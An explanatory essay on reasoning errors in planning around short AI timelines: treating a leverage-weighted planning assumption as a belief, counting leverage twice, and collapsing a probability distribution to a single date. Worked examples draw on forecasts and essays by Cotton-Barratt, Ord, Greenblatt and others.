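# Misapplications of "act as if timelines are short" reasoning

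## The argument for acting as if AI will arrive soon

"Act as if timelines are short" is common planning advice among people who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to different dates when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The advice is to plan for an early arrival even if a late one is more likely, because work done now would matter most if AI came early. The argument for this is serious, but people also draw conclusions from it that it doesn't support, so it needs to be stated exactly.

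Possible futures can be divided into a short world, where transformative AI arrives soon, and a long world, where it arrives late. Writers draw the line between them anywhere from two to twenty years ahead. A person's credence in the short world is the probability they assign to it on the evidence alone. Leverage is a separate quantity, the expected good from one unit of someone's work if a given scenario occurs. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that disputes the usual view of where leverage is highest, defines the term in much the same way and keeps it strictly separate from probability.

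Acting as if something is true means using it as a premise in planning without becoming more confident that it is true. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% is acting, in that one respect, as if it will rain, even though she thinks it probably won't.

### Cotton-Barratt's premises

Owen Cotton-Barratt set out the argument with explicit premises and some numbers in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a 2015 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He compared futures in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years (by 2035) with futures in which it arrives in the 50 years after that. He left out the possibility that no such AI arrives before 2085, since current work is probably less important in that case. He wrote that almost everyone agreed the later period was much more likely.

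The argument starts from uncertainty about when people will have to face the risk from AI. Anyone working on safety today therefore faces several possible deadlines and has some choice about which to aim for.

The argument also relies on diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt reasoned that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and also defended this claim in a series of posts on how to prioritise research. Every doubling of resources then adds the same amount, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that the problem will receive before someone needs the solution.

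The last premise is that more people will work on the problem later. If AI comes in 2070, researchers in a richer world will have spent several decades working to make it safe. If it comes in 2030, a small field will have had only fifteen years. A year of research done in 2015 is a larger share of the total if AI comes early, so it makes more difference. A reader of the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project made the same point, arguing that if AI might arrive in 10 years or in 50, and much of the safety research will happen after year 20, someone working now contributes a larger share of the total in the 10-year case.

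Cotton-Barratt concluded from these premises that people may do too little work on scenarios in which AI arrives early, even though those scenarios are unlikely. If AI does arrive early, nobody can go back and do that work.

To see how much this might matter, he wrote the value of a little extra work on a problem as the probability of facing that problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. With S for the soon problem and L for the later one, the comparison becomes:

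v(S) / v(L) = p(S) / p(L) × n(S) / n(L) × r(L) / r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, r is the total work it will get by the time it matters, and n measures how relevant work done today will turn out to be. The term n is included because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to foresee its details, and the more of today's work will turn out not to apply. Ord called this nearsightedness in the 2014 essay. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early is worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

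Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | five, from 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the time it matters, later to soon | five, from 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, later to soon | five, from 1 to 10 | 3 |

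With the medians, 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 is about 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the soon problem was worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though the soon problem was less than a quarter as likely. By the same formula, this advantage disappears once the expected work on the soon problem rises from a tenth to about a third of that on the later one.

That calculation assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which fields grow exponentially and a 1% boost now leaves the field 1% larger permanently. With logarithmic returns, a 1% boost adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline falls, so the value of a unit of work depends on the percentage it adds to the work already done. The ratio is then 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes work on the *later*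 problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two results. He concluded only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the models "weakly suggest" more attention to early AI. He also warned that swapping one colleague's estimates for another's could reverse the answer. Multiplying the estimates for the first model gives anywhere from about 0.12, using the lowest, to 153, using the highest.

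Cotton-Barratt gave people's pride as another reason to suspect neglect. If the chance of early AI is 1%, then in most of the cases where AI doesn't arrive early, that chance will look much smaller in hindsight, perhaps zero. He observed that it is hard to ask someone to give twenty years to work that will very likely look like a waste afterwards.

### Reasons for higher leverage in a short world

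The debate in 2026 concerns much nearer dates and includes more reasons for acting as if AI will arrive soon. Toby Ord (2026) returned to the subject that March in *Broad timelines*, which argued for spreading one's probabilities over a wide range of years. In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of the particulars but held that most people should still focus on short timelines. His milestone was the full automation of AI research and development, to which he gave perhaps a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five.

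He lists neglect first, as he did in 2015. Few people are doing the work now, and if AI comes soon, there will not be time for many more to join them.

He also thinks that work for a short world is easier to target, because less will have changed by the time it is needed. Someone preparing for AI in 2028 can make a fair guess at which companies will build it, by what methods and under which government, while all of that is open for 2045. Nearsightedness is therefore also a reason to favour work for a short world.

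Greenblatt's third reason, which Cotton-Barratt's simple model leaves out, is that short worlds are more dangerous, and most kinds of work achieve more where the danger is greater. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% in the short world and 5% in the long one, and that a project would remove a tenth of the risk in either. It would remove two percentage points in the short world and half a point in the long one, so it would achieve four times as much in the short world even if both worlds were equally neglected. Greenblatt notes that this reason depends on his views about the level of risk and about which interventions work best. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney makes a related argument that someone who thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely overall may think most of the risk lies in unusually fast futures. The typical catastrophe would then happen as early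 as the 20th percentile of that person's timelines.

Greenblatt's fourth reason is psychological. He finds it easier to work in "near mode", thinking concretely about things close at hand, when he targets worlds where AI arrives soon, and he expects this to guard against some of the biases of abstract speculation.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), Ord accepted much of this argument. He agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it targets the period when society is least prepared.

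Besides these four reasons, Greenblatt's advice to *most people* depends on his rather high credence in early arrival and on a claim about transfer. Transfer is the share of the value of work aimed at one scenario that remains if another scenario occurs. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer well to long ones, and work aimed at long timelines to transfer less well to short ones. Delaney similarly argues that people who plan for early AI will have time to change plans if it arrives late, while people who plan for late AI won't if it arrives early. Delaney makes an exception for projects such as community building, which take many years of sequential work and can't be rushed at the end.

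### Decision weight

Credence and leverage combine by multiplication. The decision weight of a scenario is its credence times its leverage, divided by the sum of that product over all scenarios:

decision weight of scenario i = (credence in i × leverage in i) / (sum of credence × leverage over all scenarios)

The division only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose a person's credence in the short world is 0.3, and her work would count four times as much there as in the long world. If her leverage in the long world is set at 1, multiplying credence by leverage gives 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for the short world and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for the long one. Her credence in the short world remains 0.3, but that world gets 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.7), or 63%, of the decision weight, and the long world gets 37%.

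She can use these weights to compare plans. Suppose one plan delivers ten units of useful work in the short world and none in the long, a second delivers ten in the long world and none in the short, and a general-purpose plan delivers six in either. If she weights the worlds by credence alone, the plans score 3, 7 and 6, and she should choose the plan for the long world. If she uses the decision weights, they score 6.3, 3.7 and 6, and the plan for the short world is slightly ahead of the general one.

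Any leverage ratio above one gives the short world more weight than its probability. The short world gets more than half the weight only if the ratio exceeds the odds against it, which here are 7 to 3, or about 2.3. For someone with a credence of 0.1, the same fourfold leverage gives the short world only 31% of the weight.

The forum writer tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, worked through a calculation of this kind for Multiplier, a newsletter of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. It starts from "decision importance", the share of the important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, rather than from credence in an arrival date. Greenblatt had endorsed rough figures in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. tlevin then multiplied the first period's share by three and the last period's by one third, and left the middle two unchanged.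 Rescaled to total 100%, the shares are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

Adjusting for leverage can reverse a decision. In tlevin's example, a person chooses between a policy job now and a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make each later year of work 40% more effective until 2036. The degree is the better choice before the adjustment but not after it, because the two years of study fall in the period that now carries the most weight. tlevin adapted the multipliers from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes that they may be totally wrong.

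If the credences and leverages are right, what follows is that the short world deserves more effort than its probability alone would earn. Ord describes hedging in nearly the same terms, as a shift to focus "somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant". People often attach further claims to this conclusion, and it supports none of these:

- AI will come soon. (The person in the example thinks it more likely than not that it will come late.)
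- AI will come in a given year, when all she has put a number on is a whole range of early dates.
- Everyone has this leverage, although the factor of four described one person's work and someone with other skills or in another job might have a factor of one, or less.
- Actions taken for the short world are free if AI comes late, an outcome to which she gives a probability of 0.7.
- Each person should work on the short world, as opposed to the field as a whole giving it a larger share of its combined effort.

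## Taking a planning assumption for a belief

Someone may plan for early AI because her work would matter most in that case. That reason is not evidence about when AI will arrive, so it should not make her more confident of an early date. The mistake is easy to make because she would use the same sentence, "AI will come soon", to state her planning assumption and to report a belief. The weight she gives early AI in her decisions is also a percentage, so it is easy to mistake for a probability.

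### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers call the attitude behind a planning assumption acceptance. Michael Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argues that people reason about what to do from more than their beliefs. Practical pressures can make it reasonable for a person to take something for granted in one context that she would not take for granted in another, and that she may not believe. Bratman distinguished this from merely supposing something and from pretending.

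*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) recounts one of Bratman's examples. The subcontractors on a building project each give a range of prices, and the planner accepts that every job will cost the top of its range. This is reasonable because running out of money halfway is worse than having some left over. But she need not believe it, and she would name a lower figure if asked to guess the final bill. If a bookkeeper then mistakes her total for a forecast and adds his own safety margin, the project carries two margins for the same risk.

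L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) contrasts a passive feeling of belief with an active policy of acceptance. People can choose which premises to work from, but not what feels true to them. Cohen had earlier given the example of a lawyer who accepts, for professional purposes, that his client is not guilty, although he doesn't believe it. The lawyer needs both attitudes, because if defending clients convinced him that they were all innocent, he would give them bad advice about when to settle.

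Bratman lists four differences between belief and acceptance, and all of them apply to planning for early AI.

| | Belief | Acceptance | In planning for early AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Stays the same from one context to another | Can vary with the context | She can assume an early date when choosing a project and drop the assumption when making a forecast |
| Reasons | Aims at truth | Can respond to practical considerations | High leverage is a reason to plan for early AI and no reason to expect it |
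| Control | Not normally under direct voluntary control | Can be under direct voluntary control | She can give up the assumption if her leverage falls |
| Consistency | A person's beliefs should fit together | What she accepts in different contexts need not | She can plan one project for 2028 and another for 2045 |

People can accept probabilities too. In one of Lennertz's examples, a man thinks there is a 1–5% chance that his keys are in his office, but his partner won't help him look unless he grants that the chance is 25%. If he needs the help, it is reasonable for him to accept that figure and search accordingly, even though he still thinks the keys are almost certainly somewhere else.

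### Counting leverage twice

In the running example, a credence of 0.3 and fourfold leverage gave the short world 63% of the decision weight. If the person later remembers 63% as her probability of early AI, she will apply the fourfold leverage a second time when she next makes a plan.

The effect is easiest to follow in odds. Her credence of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, and each multiplication by four quadruples the first number. Suppose she is choosing between a plan that delivers ten units of useful work if timelines are short and none if they are long, and a general plan that delivers seven units either way.

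| Times she counts leverage | Odds on the short world | Weight on the short world | Score of the short-world plan | Score of the general plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% | 3.0 | 7 |
| 1 | 12 to 7 | 63% | 6.3 | 7 |
| 2 | 48 to 7 | 87% | 8.7 | 7 |
| 3 | 192 to 7 | 96% | 9.6 | 7 |

Counting leverage once is correct, and it makes the general plan better. Counting it a second time makes the short-world plan better, and by the third count she is close to certain of early AI, although she has no new evidence. She can work out what she loses by this mistake from her original numbers. If leverage in the long world is 1, the short-world plan is worth 0.3 × 4 × 10 = 12, and the general plan is worth 0.3 × 4 × 7 + 0.7 × 7 = 13.3. By choosing the short-world plan, she loses about a tenth of the value of her work.

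The same mistake can also lower a credence. Suppose a colleague has seen the same evidence, but his skills would count for only half as much if AI came early. His decision weight for the short world is 18%. If both people treated their decision weights as beliefs, one would think early AI likely and the other would think it unlikely, only because they have different jobs, which don't affect when AI arrives.

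AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen avoids this mistake in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means AI that has very large effects on the world the way humanity does, by working out how to work things out. He expects everyone to die if AGI comes within five years, because nobody will have learned to control it by then. He therefore wants most safety researchers to be open to ideas that will probably help only in twenty years. He adds that none of this makes an early arrival less likely. He gives AGI only a 3–10% chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years, but he bases that estimate on what he thinks current AI lacks.

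### How a premise becomes a belief

Few people would defend multiplying by leverage twice, but someone with a vague credence can easily do it without noticing. She might put the probability of early AI at "somewhere between 20% and 40%". To make a calculation she has to settle on a number, and Lennertz argues that practical considerations can legitimately affect which one she works with. If she picks 40% because early AI is the case that matters most, and then multiplies by four for the same reason, early AI gets 73% of the weight. If she had started from 20%, it would have got half.

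Benson-Tilsen worries about groups making a "bucket error", which means treating two different claims as if they must both be true or both be false. The claims here are that AGI comes soon and that "we" are going to be motivated to work together to prevent disaster. In a group that has merged the two, anyone who doubts the early date seems to be doubting the common effort, and professing an early date becomes a way to show commitment. Benson-Tilsen does not measure how common this is.

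He also worries that many people defer to others, which he takes to include updating on their actions and "vibes". Actions are a poor guide to credence when leverage is high. Suppose a woman switches from a project that is useful only if AI comes late to an equally good one that is useful only if it comes early. If work has four times as much leverage when AI comes early, she should switch at any credence in early AI above 20%. A colleague who overlooks leverage will infer that she thinks early AI is more likely than not. If he therefore adopts a credence of 60% and then applies the fourfold leverage himself, he will give early AI 86% of the weight in his planning and look even more committed than she did. This is a form of information cascade, in which people copy each other's conclusions and mistake the growing agreement for independent evidence, even if nobody says anything false.

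The researcher Abram Demski says in Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate between the two, that whoever he talked with most recently has strongly influenced his timelines over the past few years. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked with some colleagues, but only years away after he talked with others. His friends presumably gave him arguments as well as an example to follow, so not all of this movement was an error. Still, their arguments can't all have been new each time, and other people can easily influence an estimate that changes this much depending on who he talked with last.

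To guard against such cascades, Ryan Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring to anyone, so that other people don't count the same opinion twice. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from other people's, because he formed his by talking with a wide range of people.

### Does arguing for something make people believe it?

Someone who spends her working life warning that AI may come soon might persuade herself that it will. Psychologists have studied a related effect since the 1950s, when Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it uncomfortable to act against their attitudes and often relieve the discomfort by changing them. In the usual experiment, known as induced compliance, researchers get people to argue for something they oppose and then ask what they think of it. A 1983 experiment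 by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, on a campus alcohol ban, found a very large effect among students who felt free to refuse, but it had only ten students in each group.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a modified version of the induced-compliance experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. At nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular proposal was a rise in tuition fees. Experimenters instructed one group to write arguments for the rise. They asked a second group to do the same but stressed that the students could refuse, and they asked a third to suggest other policies for the university to examine. The students had up to five minutes to write and were told that a committee would read their arguments. At 37 of the laboratories, they had rated the proposal from 1 to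 9 at least a week earlier, and they rated it again straight after writing.

After exclusions, about 2,700 students had given both ratings. Support for the proposal rose by 1.00 point among those who argued for it freely, by 0.97 among those who argued for it on instruction, and by 0.47 among those who wrote about something else. Students noticed when they were free to refuse, but that freedom made no detectable difference to their support, which contradicts the classic finding. Arguing for the proposal raised support by about half a point (0.31 standard deviations) more than writing about something else did. Even the students who had argued freely still opposed the proposal on average, rating it 2.6 out of 9 afterwards.

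It is less clear why the students shifted. Sleegers says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the difference between students who argued for the proposal and those who wrote about something else tends to support the core of dissonance theory. But the paper allows that students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons. Its exploratory analysis also fits badly with discomfort as the explanation, because among students who argued freely, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the proposal.

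The experiment measured how much students favoured a policy, not how probable they thought an event was, and it did not test beliefs about AI. A five-minute exercise is also weak evidence about the effect of a career. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that arguing for early AI would slightly raise a person's credence in it. If the result carries over, an employee who writes warnings because her job requires them is about as susceptible to this effect as someone who volunteers to write them.

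### "Playing to your outs"

In 2022, people concerned about AI risk had a similar dispute about assuming that success was still possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI, proposed in an April Fools' Day post that people try to "die with dignity", meaning that they should improve the odds of survival even if those odds stayed tiny. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) agreed with the strategy but found the slogan depressing. He took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a player who is far behind works out which draws could still win her the game, her "outs", and plays as if one of them will come.

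Ladish anticipated the objection that this encourages people to assume "comfortable improbabilities", unlikely things that would make their plans work. He conceded the risk, but answered that a good player facing long odds keeps playing while knowing that she will probably lose. He also thought it legitimate to work on something that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan was unlikely to succeed.

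Several commenters doubted that people could keep this up. One said that people facing terrible odds consider only the worlds where their own plans might work, and warned that "once you've done that a couple times you're just living in a fantasy world". The same commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that a person can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea. A strict limit makes sense because if a plan depends on three independent assumptions, each with a probability of 30%, the chance that all three hold is 2.7%. Another commenter pointed out that people can make such an assumption without stating it to themselves, just by failing to ask whether there are approaches they haven't thought of.

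The assumption that AI will arrive early is frightening, so compared with Ladish's readers, people who adopt it are in less danger of wishful thinking and more danger of forgetting why they adopted it. A card player finds out within the hour whether her card came, but someone who plans for early AI may work from that premise for years before events contradict it.

### Hard cases

The most sympathetic case is someone who can't stay motivated without the belief. Ladish wrote that a leading alignment researcher's motivation had suffered from constantly hearing that every plan would fail, and a researcher who thinks AI is probably decades away might similarly find it hard to work with urgency. Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* examines cases in which people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something against the evidence, and proposes that these are really reasons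 for acceptance. On that view, the researcher has a reason to use early AI as a premise and can do so without changing her credence.

That may not be enough for someone who isn't motivated by a mere premise, and false confidence could still leave her better off on a particular choice. In the example above, double counting lost about a tenth of the value of the work, so she would break even if false confidence made her 11% more productive. But she would carry the inflated credence into every other choice, including those where her leverage is irrelevant, and colleagues would mistake it for an informed forecast. She also can't simply decide to believe something. She would have to change her beliefs indirectly, perhaps by avoiding people who disagree, and that would make her a worse judge of other things. Greenblatt's "near mode", in which he thinks concretely about a world where AI arrives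 soon, seems a less harmful source of urgency, since a person can picture a scenario in detail without thinking it likely. Similarly, a commenter on Ladish's post said that facing the grim odds had been important for him, but that he didn't want to be in that mood hour to hour while he worked.

"Acting as if" timelines are short adds little for people who already think early AI is likely on the evidence. For someone at 80%, fourfold leverage raises the weight on short timelines to 94%. She would choose most of the same plans without any argument about leverage, and treating the remaining 6% as zero will often be harmless. Saying flatly that AI is coming soon doesn't show that she has confused a premise with a belief, because that depends on how she reached her number. Benson-Tilsen understands Demski to put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%. Demski's friends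 influenced him, but the reasons he gives for moving towards short timelines concern AI itself, which makes them the right kind of reason for a belief even if they turn out to be wrong. One is OpenAI's o1 model, which persuaded him that the leading companies could change methods when old ones stopped working well. The other is an argument in the scenario *AI 2027* that AI need not improve at everything to become dangerous.

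Greenblatt's comment on Ord's essay is a good example of keeping a planning assumption separate from a belief, because he gives his probabilities for the automation of AI research separately from his reasons for expecting high leverage. Readers can reject his claims about leverage and still use his probabilities, or substitute lower probabilities and keep his claims about leverage. They could do neither if he had said only that people should plan on AI arriving within five years.

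### A betting test

A person who is unsure whether she has mistaken a planning assumption for a belief can ask at what odds she would bet on it. Lennertz uses a bet on rain that is easy to adapt to timelines. In the adapted bet, she wins $15 if transformative AI arrives by some agreed date and loses $10 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking at any credence above 40%. At 30% she would lose $2.50 on average, and at 63% she would gain nearly $6. An hour of her work may count for four times as much if timelines are short, but that leverage doesn't affect the calculation because the bet pays $15 whatever her job is.

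But money may be worth much less after transformative AI arrives, or she may not be alive to collect it, so her odds would again mix probability with value. The bet works better if the other side pays first. Suppose a sceptic gives her $100 now, which she spends on herself, and she promises to repay a larger sum if AI has *not* arrived by the date. Leaving interest aside, someone with a credence of 30% should agree to repay up to $143, because she thinks there is a 70% chance she will have to pay. Someone who really believed in a 63% chance should agree to up to $271. A person with a vague credence of 20–40% should have a limit between $125 and $167.

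If the person in the running example won't promise more than $143, her credence is still 30% and she is using the 63% only to choose her plans. If she would willingly promise $250, her credence has risen to about 60%, and she should ask herself what raised it. A new result in AI research or an argument she hadn't heard before could justify the change. If the only reason she can think of is how much her work would matter if timelines are short, she should go back to 30%.

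## Reducing a range of dates to one year

Someone who keeps her beliefs separate from her planning assumptions can still misuse the beliefs. Her timelines are a probability distribution over many years, which is awkward to plan with, so she may be tempted to replace it with a single date and plan as if AI will arrive then. Her plan would then ignore every other year, however likely she thinks it is.

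She might choose the most likely year (the mode), or the median, the year by which she thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. If she finds the leverage argument persuasive, she might choose the earliest year she finds credible, because that is when she would be least prepared.

These dates can be years apart even in one person's forecast. Toby Ord's main example in *Broad timelines* is Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is well known for expecting AI early. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest 10% of his probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who adopted this forecast could end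 up planning for 2027, 2028 or 2030, and in each case would ignore a 10% chance that AI was more than 25 years away.

Even the "most likely" date depends on how the future is divided up. Ord splits the same forecast by US presidential term and gets a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% in all later terms. The next term is the most likely one, even though the most likely single year falls in the current term.

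### What a single date hides

Suppose a person can choose between four specialised plans and a flexible one. Each specialised plan delivers ten units of useful work if AI arrives in the period it is meant for and two units otherwise. The flexible plan delivers six units no matter when AI arrives. With Kokotajlo's probabilities, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Chance that AI arrives in the right period | Expected value |
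|---|---|---|
| For the current term | 28% | 4.2 |
| For the next term | 35% | 4.8 |
| For the term after that | 13% | 3.0 |
| For all later terms | 24% | 3.9 |
| Flexible | any period will do | 6.0 |

If she assumes any one period, the specialised plan for that period seems better than the flexible plan, by ten units to six. But across the whole distribution, the flexible plan is better than all four specialised plans. Planning for the most likely period would reduce the expected value of her work by a fifth.

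The plan for the current term and the flexible plan are equally good if her leverage is about 2.6, meaning that work counts about 2.6 times as much when AI arrives in the current term as when it arrives later. Above that, the plan for the current term is better. But she has to do the multiplication to find this out. If she simply assumes an early date, she will choose the plan for the current term whether her leverage is 5 or 1, even though the flexible plan is better at 1.

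Using a single date also makes a partial loss look like a total loss or no loss at all. Ord's example is writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning it, finding a publisher, writing it, waiting for publication and giving readers a year or more to absorb it. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared advanced AI was too close. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another.

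He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. His distribution for the arrival of transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, with about a one in five chance of arrival within five years. A new book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come late. He would have counted the book as worthless if he had planned only for 2028, and ignored the risk of it coming too late if he had planned only for his median.

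The 80% figure covers only the risk that the book arrives too late. Ord adds that the neglect of AI safety today also favours immediate work, and can matter more than that risk. Suppose a quick project would produce results in time whether AI comes early or late. If leverage is the same in both cases, the book is the better choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the quick project when it arrives in time. If leverage is four times as high when AI comes within five years, the book has to do at least twice as much good. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that when the best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

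Forecasters face a similar problem when they reduce each input of a model to a single value. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes between the median of many simulated arrival dates and the date the model produces when every input is set to its median. These dates sometimes differ significantly, so using the median of each input doesn't always produce the median arrival date.

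Ord thinks everyone's distribution should be wide, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow one would give very little chance to some of them seeing things more clearly. Many of those people also have wide distributions. The research organisation Epoch AI summarised leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years long. Someone who has studied the evidence closely may reasonably give other people's opinions less weight than Ord does. Ryan Greenblatt says that deferring to others would make his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but would make little difference to what he recommends.

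Some apparent disagreements also come from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it will more likely take ten or twenty. A person can believe both, as Ord does. If either of them gives a single number instead, most listeners will miss how much the two agree, because they hear "four years" as "between three and five".

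### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo has changed his mind since Ord wrote. In autumn 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That report was the biggest reason Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The group, which includes Kokotajlo, published the update on 10 November and warned that its modelling might contain errors because it had worked quickly.

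All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo gave nearly the same event a 27% chance by 2028 in the forecast that Ord used.

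These dates had already moved once that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 timelines update* that Lifland's median for the automation of coding had fallen from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Less than three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027. Anyone who had planned around his medians would have had to revise those plans in April and again in November. A full distribution can be badly wrong too. Even the most aggressive of the group's August models gave less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration as the group now infers from METR's report.

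Other recent forecasts sound similar but are about different events. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). In December 2025 he had predicted five to ten years. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, Inc. Russia reports. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains in AI capabilities within a year or two, a claim about the speed of progress and not the date of a finished system.

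The widest gap is between two forecasts that Lee (2026) compares in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, an article on whether such predictions can be scored. The last prediction in the annual *State of AI Report* is "AGI 2027", with no definition. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, has a median of 2050. But LEAP's definition, in Lee's summary, requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's report. The 23-year gap therefore reflects differences in definition and timing as well as opinion.

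Some of the disagreement is real. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that people are overreacting to METR. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle are much shorter in real work than in tests. He finds that between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than popular forecasts implied. By contrast, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks forecasts against 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had mostly expected too little. Todd relied largely on benchmark scores and revenue, while Naam looked at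 the length of real research tasks, so both could be right about what they measured.

A planner has to decide which event matters to her work before she uses anyone's predicted date. Someone who wants to influence how companies automate AI research needs to finish before that happens. For someone working on how governments should share the benefits of advanced AI, many of the important decisions may come after AI research is automated.

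### A master's degree, calculated four ways

For this reason, tlevin prefers to ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI. He works up to that question through his example of the master's degree, which takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective each year until 2036. He assumes her impact would otherwise be the same every year.

A student who plans by the median might assume that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033. She would then have seven years of work without the degree or five with it. Since 5 × 1.4 = 7, the two options tie.

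When tlevin replaced the median with a distribution of arrival dates, the degree came out barely ahead. To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that work counts only until AI arrives, and that the chance it has already arrived averages 10% over 2027–28, 30% over 2029–32 and 55% over 2033–36. By studying for two years, the student gives up 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 years of useful work. This is less than two full years because AI might arrive while she is studying, and any work she missed after that would not have counted. She can expect 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.45 = 4.6 useful years after graduating, and 40% of that is 1.84, so the degree is ahead by 0.04 years, or about two weeks.

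However, work will still have value after AI reaches a given level of ability, because people will go on making important decisions about AI. tlevin therefore used Greenblatt's figures for when those decisions will occur. By studying, the student misses the 15% that occur before 2029, but she is 40% more effective during the 45% that occur between 2029 and 2036. She gains 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 and loses 0.15, so the degree is now more clearly the better choice.

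The last step is to allow for leverage. If her work counts three times as much before 2029, she loses 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 by studying and still gains only 0.18, so she should take the job.

| Basis of the calculation | Cost of studying | Gain from the degree | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival at the end of 2033 | 2 years | 2 years | Tie |
| Distribution of arrival dates (invented numbers) | 1.8 years | 1.84 years | Degree, barely |
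| When important decisions fall | 0.15 | 0.18 | Degree |
| The same, with threefold leverage before 2029 | 0.45 | 0.18 | Job |

If *m* is the leverage of work before 2029 compared with work in 2029–36, the degree loses 0.15*m* and gains 0.18. These are equal when *m* is 1.2, so the student should take the job if her work counts more than 20% more before 2029. The multiplier of one third that tlevin applied to the years after 2036 doesn't affect this choice, because the degree makes no difference by then.

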